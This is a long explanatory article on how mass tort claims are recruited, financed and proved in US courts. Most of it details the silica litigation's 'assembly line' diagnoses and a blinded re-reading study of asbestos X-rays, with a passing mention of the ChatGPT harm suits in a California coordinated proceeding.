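# Mass tort claim-generation scandals and lawsuits over psychological harm from AI chatbots

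## How mass injury claims are gathered and proved

A mass tort is a large number of separate injury claims against the same defendants over the same product or conduct. Asbestos, diet drugs, pelvic mesh and contaminated drinking water have each led to one in the United States. Each claimant must, in principle, prove their own injury and its cause, but in practice courts handle the cases in bulk. Federal courts use multidistrict litigation (MDL), in which a panel of judges sends related cases from many districts to a single judge for pretrial work. California's state courts have a similar process, the coordinated proceeding (JCCP). The main suits over delusions, self-harm or suicide attributed to ChatGPT are in JCCP No. 5431.

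MDLs made up about 1 percent of federal civil cases in 1991. Engstrom, Holland-Stergar and Foulkes (2025), in *Managing MDLs*, a report on a meeting of judges, lawyers and scholars at Stanford Law School, put the share at 65 percent or more. The share changes when a single huge litigation closes. Thompson Hine's *Federal Rule 16.1*, a briefing from a law firm that advises defendants, puts the share at about half, with more than 200,000 cases pending in June 2026.

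When thousands of people say a product hurt them, a court has to work out who was injured and who was only recruited to sue. In several of the largest litigations, lawyers, paid recruiters and hired doctors produced claims that failed when examined, often alongside claims from people who were badly hurt. Claim generation means finding, recruiting and documenting people who may be able to sue. Most of it is legal, and it involves a chain of businesses that make money at different stages.

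### The path of a claim

Suppose a retired shipyard worker sees an online advertisement about dust and lung disease. Clicking on it leads to a call center, where staff check the worker against a few basic criteria. The money at this stage goes to broadcasters, online platforms and lead generators, the marketing firms that sell law firms the names of likely claimants. *Exposing the Litigation Financing, Advertising and Gaming Techniques* (2021) reports that yearly spending on television advertisements for lawsuits tripled in a decade and passed $1 billion. It was published by AdvaMed, the trade association of medical-device makers, who are often defendants. The ethics rules that bind lawyers do not cover lead generators. One participant at the Stanford meeting recalled "obviously fraudulent" claims from clients "with names like Kitty Kat."

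*Mass Tort Advertising and Multidistrict Litigation Filings* (Helland and Givati, 2025) found that lawyers' television advertising had a sizable effect on multidistrict litigation (MDL) filings. Advertising and lawsuits rise together, but this correlation is weak evidence on its own because firms advertise where they already expect claims. Helland and Givati therefore used election campaigns, which disrupt lawyers' television advertising for reasons unrelated to anyone's injuries. Their estimate includes both sound and unsound filings.

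The worker might instead go to the lawyer who drew up his will. That lawyer will probably pass him to a specialist and take a share of the specialist's fee, usually between a quarter and a half, according to Engstrom and Holland-Stergar (2026), in *Competition and Contingency Fees*. They give the example of five firms that together handled about 2,000 cases over the painkiller Vioxx. The firms charged every client 40 percent of the recovery. Roughly half the clients came by referral, and the lawyers who sent them received 25 percent of the fee. On a recovery of $100,000, that would be $40,000 in fees, of which $10,000 went to the lawyer who made the introduction. Clients who found the firms by themselves paid the same 40 percent. (The judge in charge of the Vioxx MDL eventually capped fees at 32 percent.)

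The specialist also advances the cost of records, experts and filing, which can reach five or six figures in a single injury case, and usually absorbs the loss if the case fails. Some firms borrow this money. Many firms appear to pass the interest on to the client, but the firm generally owes the principal whether the case succeeds or fails.

Some people need a diagnosis before they have a claim. A woman with a mesh implant has a surgical record, but a shipyard worker may have lung scarring that no doctor has looked for. To find such claimants, lawyers used litigation screening, medical testing that they arranged to identify people who could sue, not to treat them. Lester Brickman, a law professor and persistent critic of plaintiffs' lawyers, described the routine in an abstract that the blog Overlawyered reprinted. He wrote that screeners set up in motels, parking lots, union offices and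 lawyers' offices. People without medical training took work histories, technicians ran X-rays, breathing tests or heart scans, and a doctor might add a cursory examination. Brickman counted about 1.5 million people screened in five litigations, a figure Bexis (2008) quoted on a defense lawyers' blog.

The screening companies paid the doctors by volume. A defense-side paper from the Federalist Society describes X-ray readers who spent minutes on each film and earned hundreds of thousands of dollars in total, in some cases millions. Some of these doctors maintained that they had no patients and made no diagnoses, and only looked for signs "consistent with" disease. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Litigation-Driven Medical Screenings* (2005) says the motive was lawyers' wish to collect an inventory of thousands of clients. These accounts all come from opponents or critics of the plaintiffs'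 bar, but they are more credible because a federal judge documented similar practices in the silica litigation.

Once the worker's lawyer files suit, the case joins the others before the MDL judge. A large mass tort may involve thousands of law firms, as the legal scholar Elizabeth Tippett (2017) told Congress, so the judge appoints a few lawyers to lead. They question the company's witnesses, hire the scientific experts and prepare the first trials for all the claimants. For this work they receive a common benefit fee, a percentage that the court withholds from the other claimants' recoveries.

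Few of the cases are tried. They usually end in a settlement that covers all of a law firm's clients or the whole litigation, often with a schedule of payments by type of injury. The lawyer's fee, the costs and any sum owed to the health insurer that paid the medical bills come out of the worker's share. RAND (2009), the policy research institute, noted that defendants typically ask for the full medical and diagnostic details during discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. If the case settles earlier, nobody provides them. A claim can therefore be paid without the defendant ever seeing how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

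### Why volume pays

Under a contingency fee, the lawyer takes a share of what the client recovers, usually about a third, and gets nothing if the client loses. Critics say this encourages weak claims, because the client risks nothing by suing. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar reply that lawyers have good reason to turn weak claims away, because they may lose the money they put into a case. They cite a survey in which lawyers refused 53 percent of the injured people who approached them, compared with 22 percent in the late 1980s.

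That reply holds for a car crash or a surgical error, where the other side will contest the individual case, but it is much weaker for an inventory of claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm has 1,000 claims, 200 of them with no proof that the client ever used the product, and that a settlement pays a flat $30,000 for each claim on the list. At a one-third fee, each claim is worth $10,000 to the firm. Checking the files at $1,000 each would cost $1 million, and removing the 200 undocumented claims would cost another $2 million in lost fees. If the settlement instead pays only for documented claims, those 200 earn the firm nothing, and it loses whatever it spent to recruit them. The firm has a financial reason to check its files only in the second case, even though its percentage fee is the same in both.

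A defendant may agree to the flat payment because checking claims costs it money too, in records, depositions and experts, and a company facing tens of thousands of suits wants above all to be done with them. Some defendants also have a use for small claims. One participant at the Stanford meeting had heard a defendant's settlement lawyers offer to pay on condition that the plaintiffs "dilute the per-case average." The participant concluded that lawyers need low-value claims to settle their high-value ones. Low-value claims aren't necessarily false, but when defendants want many of them, firms look for more clients.

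Lawyers with more clients also have more influence. Judge Jack Weinstein, who presided over several of the early mass torts, wrote of a "vacuum cleaner effect," in which lawyers collect claims in bulk to gain weight in the leadership and in settlement talks. Engstrom and colleagues report that one plaintiffs' lawyer planned to sign so many clients "that they can't ignore me." The lead lawyers might act as a check, but they seldom discuss how other firms vet their cases, and everyone assumes that somebody else is doing the vetting.

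Bulk handling cuts a firm's costs as well. By the late 1980s, if an asbestos plaintiff could prove exposure to a company's product and resulting harm, a typical case left only the amount of compensation to settle. Lawyers' work per case fell steeply. When RAND researchers later interviewed people in the litigation, including leading plaintiffs' lawyers, none had seen any sign that fees had fallen to match. More of each fee was therefore profit, so firms had more to gain from recruiting each new client.

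### General and specific causation

A claimant who did use the product and is ill still has to show that the product caused the illness, which the law treats as two questions. General causation is whether the exposure can cause this kind of harm in people, and specific causation is whether it caused this plaintiff's harm. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) uses the example of Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who in the 1950s published evidence that smokers had a higher risk of lung cancer. Such studies bear on general causation but do not establish why a particular smoker fell ill, since people who never smoked also get lung cancer and the smoker may have worked with asbestos too.

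General causation, or whether a product can cause the alleged injury, is a question common to all plaintiffs in a mass tort, and a judge can sometimes decide it once for all of them. In the litigations over the heartburn drug Zantac and the weedkiller paraquat, judges excluded the plaintiffs' experts on general causation, and broad categories of claims failed as a result. Specific causation, or whether the product injured a particular plaintiff, has to be argued person by person. This is the expensive part of the litigation, and a group settlement spares both sides most of it.

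### What experts may tell a jury

Both halves depend on expert witnesses, and judges decide which experts a jury will hear. For most of the twentieth century, many American courts followed *Frye* (1923), which required an expert's method to be generally accepted by scientists in the field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about a morning-sickness drug and birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess reliability themselves. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), the standard handbook for federal judges, lists the five factors the Court suggested: whether the theory can be or has been tested, peer review and publication, the error rate, the standards that govern the technique, and general acceptance.

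Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now sets the test for expert testimony. The expert must be qualified, offer testimony that would help the jury, and have applied reliable methods reliably to sufficient facts. Some courts had left doubts about reliability to the jury. The 2023 amendment to the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) ruled out that approach by requiring the side offering the expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, added that courts should not presume expert testimony is admissible.

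Courts are more skeptical of research done for a lawsuit than of research done before it. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit, the judges wanted other objective support for any opinion that an expert had developed only to testify. According to the handbook, this skepticism applies only to general causation. Nobody can study the cause of one plaintiff's illness before the plaintiff is ill, and by then a lawsuit is usually expected.

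California has its own rule on expert testimony, which will govern the ChatGPT cases in the state's coordinated proceeding. It comes from *Sargon*, a business dispute in which a small maker of dental implants sought the profits it said it would have earned as a world leader. Its expert ranked companies by how innovative they were, but inferred this from their market share. The California Supreme Court (2012) upheld the exclusion of this circular reasoning. It told trial judges to exclude opinions that are speculative, rest on material of a kind no expert could reasonably rely on, or draw conclusions the material does not support. It also warned judges not to choose between competing experts or settle scientific controversies. For new scientific techniques, California courts also still consider whether the technique is generally accepted.

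### Four kinds of bad claim

A failed mass tort claim is fraudulent only if someone knew it was false, though people who argue about mass torts often call all failed claims fraud. After a class settlement over Juul e-cigarettes, the administrator received 14 million claims and suspected that bots had filed many of them. Once the website made users prove they were human, the number of claims fell by about 130,000 a week. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, one lawyer submitted more than 40,000 claims, nearly all of them bogus, for supposed deckhands including a dog and a man who had been dead for five years. The false names did not establish who knew the claims were false, and a jury later acquitted the lawyer of criminal charges.

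Careless diagnosis is a different failing. The claimant exists and may well have breathed harmful dust, but the doctor diagnosed a disease without checking properly. *The Abuse of Medical Diagnostic Practices in Mass Litigation* (Carroll, Dixon and colleagues, 2009) describes "grossly inadequate diagnosing practices" in the silica cases. A worker with such a diagnosis may sincerely believe it, and a few may have the disease.

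Missing paperwork is more suspicious when records would normally exist. A woman who cannot produce any record of a mesh implant invites suspicion, because hospitals keep such records. A parent who cannot produce receipts for baby food from years ago does not, and sworn testimony about what the child ate may be the only possible evidence. An unsupported claim is a filed claim without basic proof of exposure or injury. It may be false, mistaken or only undocumented, and a count of dismissals does not show which.

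Last, the injury may be real but the product may not have caused it. Peter Engilis had blood cancer and blamed the weedkiller Roundup. His expert used differential etiology, which means listing the possible causes of one patient's illness and ruling them out until one remains. The expert ruled out obesity by asserting that Engilis was not obese, but could not adequately support this, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision to exclude the expert's testimony. Nobody had invented anything, but Engilis had failed to prove that Roundup caused his cancer. The court did not find that Roundup was harmless to him.

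Engstrom and colleagues also would not class two other kinds of claim as bad. The first is a valid claim worth little money, such as one from a patient whose illness was mild and brief. The second is what they call an "adventurous" claim, such as one from a person who took a harmful drug and is still healthy but sues over the fear of falling ill. Only some states allow such suits.

Recruitment also reaches people who were really hurt and did not know that they could sue. The drinking water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine base in North Carolina, was contaminated for decades. In August 2022 Congress allowed people to sue if they had lived or worked there and been exposed to the water for at least thirty days between August 1953 and the end of 1987. According to *Tech and Torts*, an article from a University of North Carolina law journal, up to half a million veterans and relatives may qualify, and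 lawyers spent more than $145 million in 2022 on advertisements to find them. A Marine who left the base in 1960 may well have first learned from a television advertisement that the law had changed.

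## Court discovery: the silica diagnoses

Silica is the main ingredient of sand and most rock. Workers who cut, drill or blast it can breathe in fine dust that scars the lungs and causes a disease called silicosis. The only effective treatment is a lung transplant. The common, chronic form usually takes at least 15 to 20 years of exposure to develop. In the early 1930s some 5,000 men dug the Hawk's Nest tunnel in West Virginia through almost pure silica with no protection, and about 1,200 of them developed the disease. Dust limits and the loss of jobs in heavy industry later cut yearly deaths in the United States from 1,157 in 1968 to 187 in 1999.

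About 40 people filed silicosis claims in Mississippi's courts in 2000, about 76 in 2001, and about 10,642 in 2002. Nearly 10,000 more followed over the next two years. In *In Re Silica Products Liability Litigation*, federal judge Janis Graham Jack (2005) compared these numbers with death records, which suggested that Mississippi should see about eight new cases a year. In an affidavit submitted by the defendants, an epidemiologist estimated 36 to 73 a year, still far below the number of claims filed in 2002.

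In 1988 the Centers for Disease Control and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency for workplace disease, issued an alert over ten cases of silicosis in one Texas county. Neither agency reacted to the thousands of cases claimed in Mississippi, and officials at the state's health department, medical association and medical school knew of no increase. Jack called the Mississippi cases a "phantom epidemic." The claims also didn't fit the pattern of an industrial disaster, because they came from hundreds of worksites in a state that ranked 43rd in the country for silicosis deaths.

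The number of filings could rise without a rise in illness. Some plaintiffs lived in Alabama or Texas, and lawyers had reason to file all their cases at once because Mississippi was about to limit injury suits. The numbers were a good reason to examine the diagnoses, but they could not show which ones were wrong.

### From the parking lot to the lawsuit

More than 10,000 of the claims reached Jack's court in southern Texas as an MDL against over 250 companies. N&M, a small screening company in Mississippi, had helped generate about 6,757 of those claims. Heath Mason was 21 when he founded it with Molly Netherland. Neither had medical training, and the company never had a medical director. It began with asbestos cases, and around 2001 law firms started asking it to look for silicosis.

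The first names came from the law firms' lists of existing asbestos clients, and mailings and advertisements brought in others. Receptionists or temporary staff answered a toll-free line and asked callers about their work. The law firms decided how much exposure was enough. One wanted at least five years, and others accepted much less. When the judge asked Charles Foster, who owned a rival company called RTS, what training he had in diagnosing silicosis, he answered, "Whatever the criteria the law firm sets."

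For each screening, the company parked a van with an X-ray machine outside a hotel, a K-Mart or a Sizzler restaurant. A receptionist confirmed the client's work history and a technician took an X-ray, which no doctor had ordered. Mason, who had taken a three-day course, ran the breathing tests himself. At the screenings for one law firm, Campbell Cherry, a radiologist named Ray Harron then read the X-ray, examined the client for about two minutes and announced his diagnosis. A receptionist told those he diagnosed with silicosis that they could choose any lawyer, and that one from Campbell Cherry was waiting nearby.

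Harron was a B-reader, a doctor with a NIOSH certificate in classifying chest X-rays for dust disease on a standard scale. He recorded what he saw by marking boxes on a form. Typists turned the marks into a written report and stamped his signature on it. He had not written, read or personally signed any of the roughly 6,350 reports in this litigation that carried his name.

Some law firms wanted a second reading. If the second reader did not find silicosis, N&M sent the film to a third, and Mason thought it possible that some films had gone to a fourth. Repeated reading produces more false positives. Suppose, with invented figures, that each reader independently would wrongly diagnose disease in 20 percent of healthy films. A company that tries up to three readers and stops at the first positive will get a false positive on 49 percent of them. Other firms kept Harron's positive reading even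 after two later readers had found nothing. The screeners told clients who tested negative to come back later and try again.

The reports also had to contain a definite diagnosis. George Martindale, a radiologist in Mobile, Alabama, had been writing ordinary X-ray reports, in which he described a film as at most "consistent with" a disease. Campbell Cherry faxed N&M a paragraph diagnosing silicosis "within a reasonable degree of medical certainty," and Mason persuaded Martindale to accept it. Mason thought the wording came from Harron's reports.

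Campbell Cherry paid N&M $750 for each person who both received a diagnosis and signed up as a client, and nothing for anyone else. The firm had about 4,256 plaintiffs in the MDL, so N&M probably earned about $3.2 million from the firm. A second firm, O'Quinn, Laminack & Pirtle, had about 2,000 plaintiffs and paid $335 for each positive diagnosis. Harron received $125 a person and Martindale $35 a film. Unlike a screener that charges a flat fee per X-ray, N&M lost its whole fee when a person's lungs were healthy. Mason testified that "you had to do large numbers."

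### Nine thousand plaintiffs and twelve doctors

Early in 2004 Jack ordered every plaintiff to complete a fact sheet, a sworn form listing their exposure, diagnosis and doctors. By February 2005 she had about 9,083 of them. The forms listed roughly 8,000 doctors who had treated the plaintiffs, but only 12 who had diagnosed silicosis. Almost none of the 12 had treated the people they diagnosed, or even worked in the same city.

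Ordinary doctors do miss occupational disease. Barry Levy, a prominent specialist in occupational medicine and one of the 12, had written that this happens when doctors fail to ask patients what they do for a living. But Levy diagnosed these plaintiffs from his office in Massachusetts without speaking to any of them.

Defense lawyers questioned Martindale under oath in October 2004. The fact sheets listed him as the diagnosing doctor for 3,617 plaintiffs. He had produced their reports on 48 days, at an average of 75 a day. He said he had not diagnosed any of them. He did not know the criteria for silicosis, and he had assumed that another doctor had already examined the plaintiffs and that he was providing a second check on their X-rays.

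Two more doctors, Glynn Hilbun and Kevin Cooper, had done brief physical examinations at N&M's screenings. Both testified that they had never diagnosed anyone with silicosis. N&M had later given them typed forms that contained a diagnosis, and Cooper signed 249 without reading them. Mason denied that N&M had put the diagnosis there. The plaintiffs' lawyers said that Martindale's testimony had surprised them, hinted that the defendants had "flipped" him, and offered to bring the other doctors to court. The judge ordered all the diagnosing doctors to come, and most testified before her over three days in February 2005.

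By then the defendants had compared the plaintiffs' names with the records of the Manville Trust, which pays asbestos claims against the bankrupt manufacturer Johns-Manville. At least 6,000 of the silica plaintiffs had already filed claims for asbestosis, the lung scarring that asbestos causes. On an X-ray, silicosis shows as small round spots, mostly in the upper lungs, and asbestosis as irregular lines, mostly in the lower lungs. One person can in theory have both, but John Parker, who used to run NIOSH's B-reader program and testified for the defendants, had never seen a patient who did. The overlap was strong evidence that many claims were false, but it did not show whether the false ones were the asbestos claims, the silica claims or both.

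Harron had previously read X-rays of 1,807 of the plaintiffs for asbestos suits, and in 99 percent of them he had recorded only the irregular marks of asbestosis. When he read X-rays of the same people for the silica suits, he found signs of silicosis in every case. Asbestosis scars are permanent, so the earlier marks should still have been there. Harron attributed the first examples defense lawyers showed him to normal day-to-day variation in a reader's judgment, then conceded that they were about as wide a variance as one could get. As the lawyers prepared to show him eight more, he asked for a lawyer, and he did not return to the witness stand.

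James Ballard, a B-reader for RTS, read one woman's X-ray as asbestosis for an asbestos suit, then read the same film as silicosis for a silica suit. The defendants had 12 more such pairs of readings. Ballard suggested that someone might have mixed up the films. He also admitted that knowing which dust a person had breathed "could sway" him, because he would then look harder for signs of that disease. This kind of bias can lead a reader to make thousands of wrong readings without deliberately faking any.

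Levy had completed 1,239 evaluations in 72 hours, less than four minutes each. In an earlier case with a single plaintiff, he had spent 17.6 hours and his assistant another 46. He withdrew five of his diagnoses on the stand when lawyers showed him conflicting readings. Todd Coulter, a Mississippi internist, had used the same sentence, with the same misspelled word, in all 237 of his reports. The sentence placed the scarring in the lower lungs, where asbestosis usually appears.

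The readers' grades were also suspicious. Readers grade each film from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) and add a second figure for the other grade they considered. A 1/0 is a grade 1 that the reader nearly called normal, and it is the lowest reading that can support a diagnosis. Of 6,510 readings the plaintiffs disclosed early on, more than 92 percent were 1/0 or 1/1, the two mildest positive grades, and under 2 percent were 2/1 or higher. W. Allen Oaks, another of N&M's readers, graded 408 of his 447 films 1/0 and the other 39 1/1.

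Parker found the lack of variation in Oaks's severity grades "stunning." Screening can be expected to find milder disease than a hospital sees, so mostly low grades would not be odd in themselves. But grades would be expected to vary, because readers disagree about severity more than about anything else on the form, and silicosis gets worse over time. Oaks's films came from people spread fairly evenly between the ages of 50 and 80, and he agreed that the older ones should have shown more advanced disease.

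### What a diagnosis of silicosis requires

Nobody disputed how a doctor should diagnose silicosis. The plaintiffs' own brief listed three criteria: enough exposure to silica long enough ago, an X-ray with marks typical of silicosis, and no good reason to think something else had caused them. Jay Segarra, a lung specialist who had diagnosed one plaintiff in the MDL, said the process took him 60 to 90 minutes.

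Jack concluded that virtually all the diagnoses failed on the exposure history criterion alone. Mason explained that a screening company would no more ask a doctor to take a work history than ask a lawyer to wash his car. N&M's receptionists or the law firms' staff collected the histories, which said little or nothing about how much dust a person had breathed, how often, or whether the person had worn a mask. Levy diagnosed silicosis in a man who reported 27 years of exposure as a teacher "who worked around sandblasting" at a school. Another of his reports concerned a man who had repaired pianos for 30 years.

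The doctors who read the X-rays broke the rules of the scale they used. The International Labour Office, the United Nations agency that maintains the scale, designed it so that researchers could compare studies from different countries. Under its guidelines, readers should know nothing about the person beyond what the film shows. The guidelines also warn against using the scale to decide compensation. NIOSH uses B-readers to decide which coal miners may transfer to less dusty work, and requires two to agree. In most of the silica cases one positive reading was enough, and the readers knew which disease the lawyers wanted. Oaks testified that he reported only the disease the screening company had named, even when the film also fitted the other disease. The judge noted that a blinded re-reading of asbestos X-rays had also contradicted the plaintiffs' readers.

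Most of the doctors skipped the last criterion, ruling out other causes, and Harron denied that it was a criterion. Many things besides silicosis leave similar shadows on a film, including tuberculosis, fungal infections, rheumatoid arthritis, lupus, heart failure, obesity and a badly taken X-ray. Harron diagnosed silicosis in a man who had worked for a coal company, although Harron himself said the film was equally consistent with the lung disease that coal dust causes. N&M's form had no question about coal. Harron marked both irregular and round shadows on a single form for another plaintiff, Barry Barrett. The typist produced two reports from it, one diagnosing asbestosis and the other silicosis, and neither mentioned the other.

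Levy did use statistics to try to rule out other causes. He excluded one fungal disease in the Mississippi schoolteacher because almost all American cases occur in California and Arizona. Jack replied that the same reasoning would rule out most of the silicosis diagnoses, since silicosis is also very rare in Mississippi. Her argument holds for the 10,000 claims as a group but is weaker against any one plaintiff, because a man who sandblasted for 20 years runs a far higher risk than the average Mississippian. Identifying such men required proper work histories, which the doctors did not have.

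Judge Jack called the system "assembly line diagnosing" and wrote that the diagnoses "were manufactured for money." One person took the work history, another examined the client, another read the X-ray and another signed the diagnosis, and each assumed that somebody else had done the careful part. Martindale thought another doctor had made the diagnosis. Levy thought doctors had spent about 90 minutes with each plaintiff, following a protocol he had written, but lawyers and clerks had filled in the histories. An arrangement like this can produce false diagnoses even if most of the people in it believe what they are told. But Jack found that Martindale knew his diagnostic paragraph was untrue, and that each lawyer must have known that at least some of the claims were false.

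### What the judge ruled

Accounts of the case often overstate how broad the ruling was. For example, Behrens and Schaecher (2010), in *RAND Institute for Civil Justice Report on the Abuse of Medical Diagnostic*, say the judge declared that all but one of ten thousand cases rested on "fatally unreliable" diagnoses. In the opinion, those words describe the diagnoses of one law firm, O'Quinn.

Jack had no power to rule on the evidence for most of the plaintiffs. The suits relied on state law, and a federal court can hear such a suit only if no plaintiff is a citizen of the same state as any defendant. The defendants had moved the cases out of state court, so they had to prove that this condition was met, and they failed. Jack sent 90 cases, with nearly 10,000 plaintiffs, back to the state courts. She kept 19 newer cases until she could decide whether she had jurisdiction, and recommended returning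 another to a federal court in Georgia.

That left *Alexander*, a case with 100 plaintiffs that O'Quinn had filed directly in her court. There she excluded the testimony of Harron, who had diagnosed 99 of the plaintiffs, and of Levy, who had diagnosed seven. She left the plaintiffs' claims pending and scheduled a conference on whether they could continue. She also held that O'Quinn had multiplied the proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously" and ordered the firm to pay a share of the defendants' costs for the February hearings. She estimated those costs at $825,000. *Alexander* accounted for one percent of the plaintiffs, so the firm's share came to $8,250, though O'Quinn could still contest the estimate.

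Her findings of fact went much further than her orders. She examined the work of nine doctors who had issued 99 percent of the diagnoses, and said she hoped this would spare state judges from hearing it all again. She found the diagnoses unreliable across the litigation, but she did not dismiss 10,000 claims or find that all 10,000 people were healthy. Even in *Alexander*, she thought that a handful of the plaintiffs might have silicosis.

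Jack also wrote that nothing is inherently wrong with mass screening, or with taking X-rays in a van. NIOSH has its own mobile unit. A sound program needs medical supervision, and Parker added that it should mix in films known to be normal or abnormal, to test the readers. None of the doctors whose work Jack examined had done anything like this, and Jack thought this was obviously because quality control would have reduced the number of positives.

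The judge stressed that silicosis itself is a continuing tragedy, and more than a million American workers were still breathing silica dust. One plaintiff, Clark Kirkland, testified shortly before a lung transplant. His two lawyers were trying to drop him, and one of them used his questioning to argue against Kirkland's case. False diagnoses also hurt other plaintiffs. Someone with a treatable illness might never hear of it, and a healthy person might report an incurable disease to an insurer or an employer. The judge believed most plaintiffs had learned of their diagnosis from a lawyer, apparently by mail.

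In October 2004, the judge suggested using independent doctors, who could have separated the sick plaintiffs from the healthy ones. The plaintiffs' lawyers refused. During the February hearings, a Campbell Cherry lawyer promised that the plaintiffs' side would set up its own independent panel to review every X-ray. More than four months later, the judge had heard of no steps toward creating one.

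### Why the abuse came to light

Asbestos lawyers had used the same kind of screening for years without being held to account on this scale. RAND's *Diagnostic Abuse in Silica Litigation* (2009) examines why the silica cases went differently, drawing on interviews with more than 40 people involved in these or similar suits. It attributes the difference partly to the judge, who demanded the diagnoses early, met the lawyers regularly and questioned the doctors herself. Leading lawyers told the researchers that it was unprecedented to let the defense question doctors about all of their plaintiffs in front of a judge.

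The defendants also took risks. Some defense firms did not want the cases gathered in one court or the diagnoses challenged, because they feared higher costs and reprisals from the plaintiffs' lawyers. The leading defense firm went ahead anyway. It represented many of the companies, so it could spread the cost of a large database of silica and asbestos claims, which revealed the double claims. RAND adds that silica has no signature fatal disease, so silica defendants had less to fear from a trial. A company that fights weak asbestos claims may face a plaintiff dying of mesothelioma, a cancer closely tied to asbestos, in front of a jury.

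Comparing the files was also far cheaper than examining the plaintiffs one at a time. The defendants had proposed to investigate 440 plaintiffs a year, which would have taken more than two decades. According to a press report that Behrens and Schaecher quote, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer offered to settle all the cases for $1 billion and called this a bargain because fighting them would cost the companies over $1.5 billion. That argument holds only if nobody can check 10,000 claims affordably, but the fact sheets and the Manville records exposed the pattern without a full investigation of each person.

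Luck played a larger part than RAND's list suggests. At her first conference with the lawyers, in December 2003, Jack said that if she had to decide that day, she would send all the cases back to state court. Instead, she let the parties collect evidence first, and reached much the same answer 18 months later. If she had ruled at once, the claims would have scattered across some 19 Mississippi counties, where no single judge would have seen that the same 12 names kept recurring. The discovery depended on the defendants' claim to federal jurisdiction, which they later lost. In the full study behind the brief, Carroll and colleagues rightly warned that the courts might not catch the same practices again.

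RAND criticized lawyers on both sides. It considered the penalty for the plaintiffs' firm too small to deter anyone, and faulted the judge for not using Rule 11, the federal rule that allows fines for baseless filings. The criticism of the judge is unfair. She explained in her opinion that the defendants had skipped the rule's "safe harbor" step, which gives the other side a chance to withdraw a filing, and that the rule does not cover claims filed in state court.

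Some interviewees said that certain defense lawyers churn claims, running up fees and then settling without seriously challenging suspect diagnoses. The only evidence for this comes from interviews, and RAND acknowledges that such conduct is hard to observe or prove. If it does happen, it would help explain how weak diagnoses could lead to settlements for so long.

### What happened to the claims and the doctors

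By mid-January 2006, more than half of the claims sent back to Mississippi and Texas had ended, most of them because the plaintiffs' own firms dropped the case. New claims against U.S. Silica, a leading supplier, fell from 19,865 in 2003 to 1,900 in 2005 and 227 in 2006. These figures come from Behrens and Schaecher, both defense lawyers; Behrens represents a group that helped pay for the RAND study. Judge Jack's opinion contributed to the fall, as did laws in several states that required silica plaintiffs to show reliable evidence of physical impairment. The dismissals do not measure how many plaintiffs were ill, because a firm may drop a client with a real disease when it has no usable diagnosis and does not want to pay for a new one.

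Some of the doctors refused to answer questions in the criminal and congressional inquiries that followed. Harron gave up his medical licenses in California and Florida and agreed to stop practicing in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. North Carolina and New York revoked his license. Mississippi's medical board also took action against Coulter and against Harron's son Andrew, who had diagnosed about 505 of the plaintiffs using his father's methods.

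The same doctors had done even more work on asbestos claims. Harron had reportedly diagnosed disease in 51,048 claims to the Manville Trust, and on one day he diagnosed 515 people. Even Segarra, whose careful method the judge had held up as the standard, had taken part in almost 40,000 positive asbestos diagnoses over 13 years, according to a 2007 newspaper report that Behrens and Schaecher cite. That is about eight a day, including weekends and holidays. At the 60 to 90 minutes per diagnosis he described in court, the work would have taken 8 to 12 hours every day. He may only have read the X-rays in many of those cases, and the standard did not depend on him, since the textbooks and the other experts also supported it.

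## Blinded re-readings and audits: asbestos X-rays and diet-drug heart scans

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that shipyards and factories once used as insulation, killed 200,000 or more American workers over fifty years, according to even the critic Lester Brickman in his *Written Statement* to Congress (2011). Mesothelioma alone was killing 1,700 to 1,900 people a year. But about nine in ten claims to the Manville Trust came from people who did not have cancer, and many of them could still breathe normally. Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2005), a defense-side law firm, cited a group of physicians, including some who had testified for plaintiffs, who agreed that only a small percentage of asbestos claims at the time involved any loss of function.

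These claimants drew on the same money as claimants who were dying. By March 2011, 96 companies had gone bankrupt because of asbestos claims, and many of them had been replaced by trusts with limited assets that paid the people the companies had exposed. Sick claimants therefore had as much reason as the companies to care whether the other diagnoses were right. In the silica litigation, the doctors' own testimony discredited their work. A more direct test of a diagnosis is to give the same X-ray or heart scan to another doctor who does not know what answer the lawyers wanted.

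### The asbestos X-rays

Joseph Gitlin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins published the best-known test of this kind in the journal *Academic Radiology* in August 2004. They gathered 551 chest X-rays that plaintiffs' lawyers had used to support lawsuits after B-readers working for the lawyers called them positive. Six chest radiologists and lung specialists, also B-readers, then read the films without knowing where they came from. The results cover 492 films and 2,952 new readings. According to *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony*, a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the lawyers' readers had found abnormal lung tissue in 95.9 percent of the films, while the panel found it in 4.5 percent of its readings.

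The two groups also disagreed about the quality of the films. The lawyers' readers rated two-thirds of them good and none unreadable, while the panel rated one-third good and rejected 5 percent. They differed less over the lining of the lungs, where asbestos often leaves thickened patches. The lawyers' readers reported such changes in 26.4 percent of cases and the panel in 7.6 percent.

PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004) reported that a group of lawyers, most of whom represented defendants, had paid for the study. Its source was Otha Linton, a co-author who had helped create the B-reader program. Gitlin had previously consulted for companies' lawyers. AuntMinnie's *Part I*, a follow-up article, traced the project to Linton and David Setter, a Denver defense lawyer who had noticed plaintiffs' lawyers going back to the same few readers. The sponsors could have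 influenced which films and readers the study used, but influencing the individual readings would have been much harder because the panel did not know whose films they were.

Some of the disagreement was normal, since earlier research had found that doctors differ on about 30 percent of chest X-rays. The two writers of the accompanying editorial acknowledged this, but they knew of no earlier study with a gap this wide and asked whether money had displaced objectivity.

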